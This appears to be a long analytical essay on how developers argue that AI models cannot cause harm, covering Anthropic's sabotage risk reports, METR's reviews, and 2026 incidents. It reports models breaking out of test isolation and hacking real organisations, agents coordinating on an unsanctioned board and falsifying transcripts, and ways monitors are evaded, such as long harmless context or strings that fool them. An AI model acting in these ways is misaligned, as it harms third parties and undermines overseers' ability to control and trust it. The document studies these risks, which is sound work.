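Qian and colleagues' eight strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini individually fixed an average of 83% of the model's original mistakes. Together they fixed 97%, because each fixed some mistakes that others missed. Luck probably explains part of the difference, since many questions had only two or three possible answers and each added scaffold gave the model another chance to guess right. Still, anyone who had tried only one scaffold would have counted many questions as beyond the system even though it could answer them with a different one.

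Repeated failures are better evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much better. Suppose a developer begins by thinking it equally likely that a working scaffold exists and that none does. Suppose also that, if one exists, each team that looks for it has a 20% chance of finding it. After n independent failures, the probability that a working scaffold exists is

0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ).

The probability is 44% after one failure, 25% after five and 10% after ten, and it takes 21 failures to bring it below 1%. The starting figures are invented, and better teams would need fewer attempts. But the calculation also assumes that the teams fail independently. Teams that use the same public scaffold, token limit or faulty connection to the model will tend to fail together, so 21 such failures may provide little more evidence than one.

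How the system failed also matters. METR (2024) advises testers to use their best-performing scaffold and to sort the remaining failures by whether better elicitation, or more effort to bring out what the model can do, could fix them. If the server system stopped because it misread the format of a payment tool, a few hours' work on the prompt might fix the problem. If it had working tools and an ample budget but kept choosing servers it couldn't afford, even after testers pointed out the mistake, the failure would be better evidence that it lacks the skill. That would support an ordinary inability argument, which doesn't depend on missing tools.

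## How developers use these limits in their risk reports

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had failed at a task despite having working tools. The report was in the model's system card, a document published with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The testers put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then looked at whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 was ineffective at this task, which is similar to the server example.

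Because the testers supplied the tools, the finding concerned GPT-4's skill rather than its access to tools. It only weakly supported the premise that nothing could make up for what GPT-4 lacked, since the testers used simple scaffolding, could not fine-tune the model, and worked with early versions. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version had improved in ways relevant to the failures, including a longer context window. If a short window had caused some of the failures, the finding was already out of date when OpenAI published it.

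In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied more directly on the agent lacking the means to do harm. The agent could browse the web, use a terminal and read from a user's connected accounts, but OpenAI launched it without ChatGPT's memory feature and restricted the terminal's network access. Both restrictions were safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page for the agent to read and follow. Without memory of earlier conversations, the agent had less private information to leak, and restricting network access made it harder to send that information out through the terminal.

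These restrictions show that the system lacks a resource, but they don't rule out a leak. The agent could still find private facts in a connected mailbox and send them out through its browser. OpenAI also described the lack of memory as a choice for the launch, which doesn't commit it to leaving memory out later. The restrictions were still reasonable as one layer of defence among several, because they removed some of an attacker's easier options.

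### A plan that has to be written down

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the most detailed public argument of this kind. Sabotage here means a model using powerful access inside an organisation, on its own initiative, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Three of the report's four main claims concern the model's goals and whether it could hide them from testers. Claim 4 is that limits on the model's ability to reason covertly and to carry out complex long-term plans "collectively make it very difficult" for it to do ambitious harm while the company's safeguards are in place.

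Claim 4 doesn't mention memory, but it depends on a lack of it. Anthropic argues that the model's hidden reasoning is too weak to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without easy detection. A saboteur with a private memory could work out its plan once and remember it. Without one, Claude must either work the plan out again in each session or find it written somewhere. Anthropic does not set the argument out premise by premise, but it can be reconstructed like this:

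1. **Need:** ambitious sabotage takes a complex plan that lasts beyond one context window or that many copies of the model share.
2. **Lack:** the model has no private way to carry such a plan from one window or copy to another.
3. **No way round:** it cannot work the plan out afresh each time without writing down its reasoning, and if it writes the plan down, a person or a monitor will probably notice.
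4. **Duration:** this stays true until one of a list of events calls for a new assessment.

Anthropic relies mainly on judgement to argue that a model would need a plan to cause a catastrophe. For each of eight pathways to catastrophe, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest actions would be. It rates copying the model's own weights to an outside server as highly complex. But a model could do worse safety research than it is capable of without an elaborate plan, and Anthropic accepts that monitoring offers only weak protection against this. It relies instead on evidence that the model has no tendency to do so.

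Anthropic argues that the model lacks a private channel because of how it is deployed. If something in a coding session gave Claude harmful aims, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe with the means it had in that context window. To influence other sessions, Claude would have to edit code, send internal messages or ask users to post things for it, and people or software monitor these channels. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to a long session in which its coding tool, Claude Code, summarizes the conversation and continues.

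Anthropic acknowledges that someone who poisoned the training data could get round this limit by putting detailed instructions into the weights, including how copies should coordinate. Every copy would then start with the same plan and have no need to pass it on. Anthropic argues that the model would still have to adapt when circumstances differed from what the attacker expected. This is a claim about the model's skill, so its lack of memory no longer supports the argument if it has been poisoned.

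### Evidence that Claude cannot plan in secret

Anthropic measured hidden reasoning by making Opus 4.6 answer maths problems without writing anything first. The model had about an even chance of solving problems that take a person 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. This fits the theory of what a model can compute in a single pass, since repetition allows more computation in parallel but adds few sequential steps. Anthropic discounted a much better result on a public maths competition because the problems had leaked.

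In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing under a monitor, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. Anthropic concludes that a model with a genuine hidden goal and similar ability would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught. This conclusion depends on how many covert actions the model's plan needs. If each action has an independent 18% chance of success, a plan that needs three has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding, compared with 18% for a plan that needs one. In some of the 82% of runs that didn't succeed, the model may also have failed at the side task without attracting attention.

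Anthropic calls the evidence from this test weak because, although it improved the prompts, it did not fine-tune the model for the test and had no human results for comparison. In another experiment, replacing the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance, which suggests that the model was not hiding a code in the wording. Based on this result, Anthropic expects no hidden code in the model's other output either, but says it has no direct evidence for this.

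The evidence about long tasks is weaker still. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company could no longer use them to show a limit. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the end, none of them thought that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model had trouble managing week-long tasks and keeping track of large codebases, but better notes and search might ease both problems.

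On a task that involved making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than double its result in Anthropic's usual set-up. The threshold, meant to represent 40 hours of expert work, was 300-fold. Anthropic inferred that its current tools might be limiting performance more than the model itself. It also called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

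### Inability inside a control argument

Claim 4 combines limits of the model itself with limits that Anthropic imposes on it. If someone else runs the weights with tools of their choice, only the model's own limits still apply.

| Part of the argument | Kind of claim | If someone else ran the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning is too weak for complex plans | Inability | It would still be true, but the model could plan in the open |
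| The model has trouble with week-long tasks | Inability | It would hold until better scaffolding or training removed the trouble |
| Copies cannot communicate unobserved | Control | It would fail at once |
| Monitors and reviewers catch visible sabotage | Control | It would fail at once |

Weak hidden reasoning, like low opaque serial depth, reduces risk only if somebody reads the visible reasoning. Claim 4 therefore does not show that Opus 4.6 is unable to do ambitious harm. Anthropic words the claim as conditional on safeguards, and its report leaves out harms in which people's intentions are central.

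In the pathway closest to the server example, much of the protection comes from control. A model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up scaffolding there, and pays for or steals computing power. Anthropic counts monitoring as a moderate protection before the escape, but monitoring no longer applies afterward. The remaining capability argument is that the model might run out of money or suffer technical errors, which Anthropic rates as only a weak protection. Anthropic puts more weight on the view that an escaped model could not easily do irreversible harm. In 2023, by contrast, the main finding on nearly the same task was that GPT-4 failed it.

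The argument about spreading plans depends on how the monitoring works. For over 90% of employees, an automatic supervisor checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces. Suppose a written plan reached 100 coding sessions, and the supervisor had an independent 10% chance of sampling each session. The probability that it would sample at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

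Sampling is therefore a minor concern for a plan that spreads widely. The supervisor must still recognise a disguised message, and one that got past it once would probably get past it 99 more times. A person must then learn of the result. The supervisor flags about 10,000 items a week, which other AI models filter and summarise before a researcher reviews the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. This monitoring doesn't cover outside customers, for whom Anthropic relies on people to report strange behaviour.

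A nearby section of the report, "Limited opportunity for collusion", covers whether Claude models that grade Opus 4.6 might help it hide misbehaviour. Despite the heading, most of the evidence is about how the models behave, not what opportunities they have. In staged situations, models acting as monitors did not overlook another copy's misconduct, and Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference for its own output. Staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, which does limit the opportunity to collude, but they read only a handful from SHADE-Arena. The 18% success rate that supports Claim 4 therefore depends largely on the judgement of a model that might have colluded with Opus 4.6.

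### METR's review

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined an unredacted copy of the report. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating and with Claim 4 but found "significant issues" in the reasoning for Claim 4. METR uses that phrase for problems that create real uncertainty but don't overturn the main conclusion. It was uncertain about Claim 3, that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden dangerous goals from its testers.

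One of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and the chief example was the survey of 16 employees. At first, 3 of them thought a replacement for an entry-level researcher was likely within three months, and 2 thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on them. Either way, a few colleagues' opinions are weak evidence that a model cannot do something.

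METR also wanted direct measurements of hidden reasoning after serious efforts to bring it out, such as further training. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5, the previous model, could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its written reasoning switched off. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 but expected it to succeed too. This evidence counts against Claim 4 more directly than the survey does, because it concerns the ability the model supposedly lacks.

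In discussing how plans might spread, METR pointed out that a plain-text message can still be hard to interpret. Some strings might look harmless to people but change a model's behaviour. The same string might also affect the models that act as monitors, so it could both spread a plan and stop the monitors from detecting it. The argument that every channel is text and is monitored would then be weaker than Anthropic hoped.

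Anthropic revised the report in response. In its review of the revision, METR withdrew its request for testable statements of what abilities sabotage needs and its objection about plans that spread among outside users. It kept its objections about missing measurements of hidden reasoning and about messages that might fool monitors.

METR (2026) also drew some of its confidence from the weeks in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. This is fair evidence about how the model usually behaves, but weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic. Outside users rarely give a model the access that Anthropic gives it, and Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the risk to come from that access. A developer also can't have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

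### Which limits lasted

The series began in October 2025 with a report on Claude Opus 4, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible later obligations. Anthropic (2025) put the limits on capability first, claiming that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks needing "more than tens of minutes of autonomous action" and could not reliably hide its reasoning. Its examples included arithmetic errors and attempts to receive payments into account numbers that the model had made up, which would make it hard for such a system to pay for its own servers.

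By February 2026, evidence about goals came first and the limits on capability had moved into Claim 4, which also appears in Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026). In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model.

| Limit | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Unreliable beyond tens of minutes | Trouble with week-long tasks | Dropped, except where the model must succeed reliably without retries |
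| Secrecy | Cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Hidden reasoning too weak for complex plans | Kept, with moderate confidence |
| Restricted access | Security measures limit what it can reach | A partial protection on some pathways | Not enough alone on any pathway |
| Spread of plans | No separate section | Watched channels, and little harm possible in one window | Watched channels |

Anthropic's assessment changed greatly in April, when it wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task its pathways require, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Someone who ran the weights independently could supply all three conditions. Anthropic also wrote, "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways." The model still lacked permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the relevant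 actions.

The passage about spreading plans barely changed. Anthropic now called the channels "text" instead of "plain-text" and conceded that some text might be impossible to interpret, much as METR had argued. It also dropped the statement that a catastrophe within a single context window was very unlikely. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission in that passage, but the reason may be the model's greater ability, since a system that can do days of specialist work might do serious damage before its context window fills.

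Difficulty acting in secret became the main limit on capability, and that limit had weakened a little. On SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, the covert success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. When a prompt told Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted only one task and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts at that task. The same prompt lowered its success rate on a second test, so the 35% figure may be luck. No recent model could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation.

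Isolation also became a weaker limit. For its most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or used software that blocks risky actions. It thought the model could probably get past at least one of these safeguards, because it had already got past earlier versions for harmless purposes. Anthropic still counted them as slight protection, since getting past them takes extra steps that a monitor might notice.

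Limits on context now partly weakened the developer's argument, because the monitors are language models too. Anthropic's current monitor caught 87% of a set of difficult cases. Its rate fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript came first, and to 32% when another 200,000 also came afterwards. Anthropic notes that the last condition is less realistic, because in practice the monitor runs many times during a transcript. METR's testers also found an attack that the monitor almost never caught. A long, mostly harmless session may therefore help a model hide harmful actions, if the model can still act effectively in it.

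In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also by a blogger, lists two disclosures that bear on the older arguments. Agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, so the controls that the argument depends on were absent. Anthropic had also exposed written reasoning to grading during training, which may teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning text. The argument from secrecy depends on those thoughts appearing in that text. In April, Anthropic had reported an error of this kind that affected 8% of the episodes in one stage of training.

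The August report also covered an unreleased "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz adds that it is for internal use only. METR drew reassurance about Opus 4.6 from weeks of public use without incident, but that kind of evidence is unavailable for a model the public never uses.

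### What outside readers cannot check

The reports mark some of the missing information as redacted. The February report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR read all five passages and thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving public understanding, although part of one could be public. It said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions, which is reassuring only about the redactions it saw. The February report also gave a figure in minutes for reasoning without written steps. The later report on Mythos Preview gives no such figure. It says only that the model does much better with written steps, and a footnote marks a redaction.

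The report omitted other information entirely. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned, for example, that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than the published scores indicated. METR took this as slightly good news about the model but slightly bad news about the rest of the evidence, since other experiments might contain undetected errors. METR again used a non-public supplement for its separate *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

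These reports are also self-assessments. Anthropic chose the pathways, ran most of the tests, employed the people it surveyed, and decided how much weight to give each protection. METR's review is a real check, and its disagreements are specific and often unflattering. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR says it reworded one minor point because of Anthropic's review, and it wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

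The hardest limits to deal with are those that support a conclusion but aren't listed beside it. Anthropic says limits on the model's capabilities are central to many of its arguments about particular pathways, but "we do not always list this directly". It lists them only where they directly stop the model. A reader might see monitoring listed as the protection against a hidden backdoor in the company's code, and not realise that Anthropic considers the monitoring sufficient because the model is bad at hiding its work. If the model became better at hiding its work, the monitoring would protect less well even though nobody had changed it.

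Anthropic partly guards against this by listing events that would put the February assessment in doubt. These events include a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a new way of reasoning largely outside readable text, and a setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. METR noticed that the list no longer included the 2025 pilot's condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. Anthropic could also introduce a longer context window or readable memory between sessions without triggering a reassessment under the list, even though either would change how much of a plan the model could carry forward.

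## How the limits changed in deployed systems

Anthropic's list of events that would call for a new assessment left out longer context windows and readable memory, although the company had added both to a released model the year before. How long such a limit lasts depends partly on who can remove it. A developer can postpone its own product launch, but it can't delay what other people do with published weights or repair a gap in the system's isolation that it doesn't know about.

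OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Nine days later, the company's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced that ChatGPT could use a web browser, a Python interpreter, the services of twelve outside companies, and a tool for searching a user's own documents. A small group of users got these tools first. The software listed the enabled plug-ins in the prompt, with instructions for calling each one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also changed the model's weights, but this method doesn't require it to.

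The browser could fetch pages but still could not submit forms, and the Python interpreter ran behind a firewall with no internet access and only temporary disk space. OpenAI accepted that the lack of internet access made the interpreter less useful, but thought it "the right initial tradeoff". By July 2025, ChatGPT agent's browser was no longer read-only and could send information out. The agent's terminal still had only restricted network access, more than two years after OpenAI set up the firewall.

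The document search could also serve as a memory for anyone who stored old conversations in its database. OpenAI published the code for developers to run themselves.

Context windows can grow just as suddenly. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's limit from 200,000 tokens to a million on 12 August 2025, 82 days after releasing the model. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), mentions no new weights, and the model kept its name.

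A published context limit may also be lower than what the model can handle. Willison (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, quotes Anthropic's March 2024 announcement of the Claude 3 models. Anthropic offered them with 200,000-token windows, although all three could accept more than a million tokens and some customers were given the longer window. Cost is one likely reason, since Anthropic's prices for Sonnet 4 depend on prompt length. A developer can argue that a short window makes a model unable to perform a task only if the published limit is the most the model can handle. Claude 3's published limit was at most a fifth of the models' actual capacity, and anyone who ran the weights independently would have had the full length.

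By mid-August 2025, Sonnet 4 needed only 50 hand-overs for work that would have taken 250 in May, so a developer who had argued in May that it would lose track of its server accounts over 250 hand-overs would have needed a new argument. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1 million-token context window* lists a 10-million-token window for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The whole month's record would fit in five windows of that size, though the usable length may be much shorter.

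The table lists these and other changes. The date for Claude's memory feature comes from AlternativeTo, a software directory, which is a weaker source than a developer's announcement.

| Limit | What changed | Date | Time since the model's release | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy working alone | Testers' software let GPT-4 delegate work to copies of itself | By March 2023 | Before release | No, the testers could not fine-tune it |
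| No browsing or outside services | ChatGPT got a read-only browser and plug-ins | March 2023 | 9 days after GPT-4 | Not stated, and the method doesn't need them |
| No code execution | ChatGPT got a Python interpreter without internet access | March 2023 | 9 days after GPT-4 | Not stated, and the method doesn't need them |
| No laboratory access | Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot | 2023 | Less than 10 months | No |
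| No computer use | Anthropic let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a desktop | October 2024 | 4 months after the first version | Yes, it came with an upgraded version |
| 200,000-token window | Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's limit to a million | August 2025 | 82 days | None mentioned |
| No memory across sessions | Anthropic gave Claude a memory feature | August 2025 | About 3 months after Sonnet 4 | None mentioned |
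| No standard link to physical devices | Anthropic previewed a specification for agents that operate them | By late 2026 | Not tied to one model | Not stated |

Most of the dated changes came within about three months of release, and only one clearly involved new weights. A developer that reviewed its safety arguments only after training a new model would have missed nearly all of them. The intervals in the table don't show how long limits usually last, because the table lists only limits that ended, and developers rarely announce that they have left a feature out.

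### Customers who build the feature first

A limit often disappears before the official launch of a feature that addresses it. When OpenAI announced its plug-ins, it said that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to their robot without waiting for OpenAI to offer a laboratory feature.

A developer keeps some control over these customers because their programs still call its servers. It can inspect the requests, close an account or withdraw the model. But it often can't tell where the model's output goes. An instruction to move a small volume of liquid might go to a robot, a simulator or a student who carries it out by hand.

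Products can also make a custom connection much easier to repeat. Anthropic has opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, to a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. Anthropic presents the standard as a way to operate devices safely, and it might well make safety checks easier to apply. It would presumably also spare a laboratory some of the work Boiko's group had to do.

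### Someone else runs the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Even if the weights stay private, outsiders may not need to steal them, because an open model with similar abilities may soon be available.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

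The average lag is a rough guide to any particular model. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly. Neither the comparison of Kimi with Gemini nor the furniture benchmark measures a hazardous skill.

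A developer might claim for a year that its newest model cannot run the servers because it has no network connection. If other people get an equally capable model four months later, they could run it with a connection for the last eight months of that year, or for the last five if the lag is seven months. The developer's claim might stay true of its own system all year, but it would be weak evidence that nobody can get the task done.

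Some open models come with licences that restrict their use, and Epoch AI marks these models separately. A licence can give a developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't prevent a user from connecting the model to a shell.

### Restrictions that were never in place

A developer can also be wrong about its own set-up. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases.

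Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Both Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had wrongly assumed that the test machines had no internet access.

A network connection is supposed to be easy to check, and Anthropic says careful checks before the tests would have helped reveal the problem. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither company noticed until Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. It had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything either.

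The mistake probably also affected how the models behaved. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, and they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 at first identified the possible harm correctly, then concluded in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it judged the target to be real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but it thinks the models might have acted differently if the prompt had disclosed the connection. If so, falsely believing that a system is isolated can be more dangerous than knowing that it is connected.

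In one run, Mythos 5 needed a service that cost money. It tried several ways to get the money and all of them failed, but the lack of money did not stop it, because it then found a free substitute that worked.

Meta assumed that one of its models was offline during a test, but Irregular had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. The model then got into a third party's service, according to Meta's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) on 6 August, after another news outlet reported it.

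Google wrongly assumed that a Gemini model working on a fictional company's systems had no route to the real internet. During that test, in May 2026, the model entered the systems of three real companies. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that the model stopped itself each time before doing further damage, and that Google did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. That may be a fair claim about the model's training, but the isolation had already failed by the time the model stopped.

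ETV Bharat says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop when it realised it had reached real companies. By Anthropic's account, that is true of Opus 4.7 but not of the research model.

Irregular ran the tests for all three developers, and its spokesperson told reporters that Google's problem was the same one that had affected other AI companies. The disclosures therefore look more like one shared failure than three independent ones, and counting them separately may make isolation seem less reliable than it is. But a mistake at one supplier was enough to undermine all three developers' tests.

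### Agents that were not alone

The attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI's models broke through a barrier that did exist. OpenAI had also wrongly assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate. They could because they shared a service that, as METR understands it, nobody had designed to keep users apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

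The board gave the agents a shared memory that OpenAI hadn't provided. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started it. The new agent received a file of the earlier agent's findings and became a coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

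METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Spera's theorem shows that safe components can become dangerous in combination, and here no one planned the combination. Tests of an isolated agent would have been a poor guide to what hundreds of connected agents could do.

Only a minority of the agents used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, about 6% took part. The other 94% may not have been isolated, because agents also communicated in other ways and METR's data missed a small part of the activity.

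Monitoring was too slow to make up for the lack of isolation. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, eleven days after the board began, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Anthropic argued that copies of its model can't coordinate unobserved. Any developer that makes this argument needs to know that its records are accurate.

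METR's findings have limits. Its investigators had so much text to analyse that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Internet access switched on deliberately

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools for their task. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses. AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

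| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in about 21% of its runs, but that figure isn't the chance that a fresh run would go wrong, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent left instructions and other material online, and later agents found and used them. AISI had intended the internet connection only to let the agents download tools, but it also gave them persistent memory. A developer who treats memory and network access as separate limits could therefore remove both by allowing network access.

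Faults in the task also contributed. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because an agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI is still uncertain how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Every run in the exercise had an internet connection and had the classifiers turned off, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. They do show that a lack of internet access would have mattered, because the agents could not have contacted those people without it.

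AISI had judged the same arrangement acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. An affordance that adds little risk to a weak model may add a lot to a stronger one, so a record of safe runs with internet access is poor evidence that the next model will be safe with it. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

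### Restrictions that held

The overwhelming majority of AISI's runs went as intended, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems. This is good news about the agents' behaviour but weak evidence that the sandbox would withstand an attack. In the most serious case, a human reviewer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted to a public software project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, which depended on people being alert.

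Restrictions on who can use a model's advanced cyber functions have a better record. AISI could switch off the classifiers because the developers trust it as a testing partner. The developers don't sell the models in that configuration, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. It didn't observe this happening, but its judgement is consistent with the fact that every incident described here happened during testing. Anthropic also ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and it reports no failure of that separation.

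Limiting a function to selected testers moves some of the risk to them. They run the model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, so they depend more on isolation, which is where the failures occurred in 2026.

### The missing denominator

How often isolation works is unknown, because no developer has published both how many runs it meant to isolate and how many stayed isolated. Anthropic comes closest, with a figure of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

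However, that figure doesn't measure how often isolation failed, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six would not include a run in which a model reached the internet and did nothing harmful there. The total consists of runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those had an open connection. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, so the count of harmful cases has also changed.

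A rate per run is also misleading because a misconfigured environment is open in every run that uses it. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same evaluation. Suppose a developer has 100 test environments, runs each of them 1,000 times, and has left one connected to the internet by mistake. Then 1,000 of its 100,000 runs are not isolated, a failure rate of 1%. If only four of those runs end in a break-in, counting break-ins would put the rate at 0.004%. Checking the connections of 100 environments would also be much less work than reading 100,000 transcripts.

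Public reports undercount restrictions that work, because these rarely make the news. They probably undercount failures too. Irregular told all the affected developers about its fault in late July, but Google's incidents became public only in September, when a newspaper reported them.

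## What a sound claim of this kind must show

An engineer who finds that every test machine is disconnected has established one premise of a rule-out argument. The developer must still show that the task requires a connection, that nothing else could substitute for one, and that all of this will stay true for the whole deployment window. Developers often leave these premises unstated, and inspecting the machines can't establish them.

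In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require any developer that bases a safety claim on tests to publish a list of the assumptions behind the claim and justify each one, withholding only details that could help an attacker. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the list were missing or inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can currently justify many of the usual assumptions well, so a strict regulator would halt a good deal of work. It is harder to dispute their point that a developer that hasn't justified its assumptions should draw no conclusions beyond the specific tests it ran.

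*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how an argument could state its claims and assumptions explicitly. The template's main claim is that a system's abilities are too limited to pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues break this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and they state the assumption behind each inference. They also record "defeaters", ways a claim could fail despite the evidence. They openly leave some assumptions unsupported, including that they have identified all the main reasons a test might understate a system's abilities. An argument that a system lacks the means to perform a task will often rest on a similar assumption, that nothing can substitute for the missing resource, and readers should be able to see that this assumption is unsupported.

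The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could attach probabilities. If an argument has four independent premises and a developer is 95% sure of each, the developer can be only about 81% sure that all four hold. To be 95% sure of all four, it would have to be about 98.7% sure of each.

### What the task needs

Showing that a task needs a resource requires analyzing the task. Goemans and colleagues begin with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. They recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, since a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

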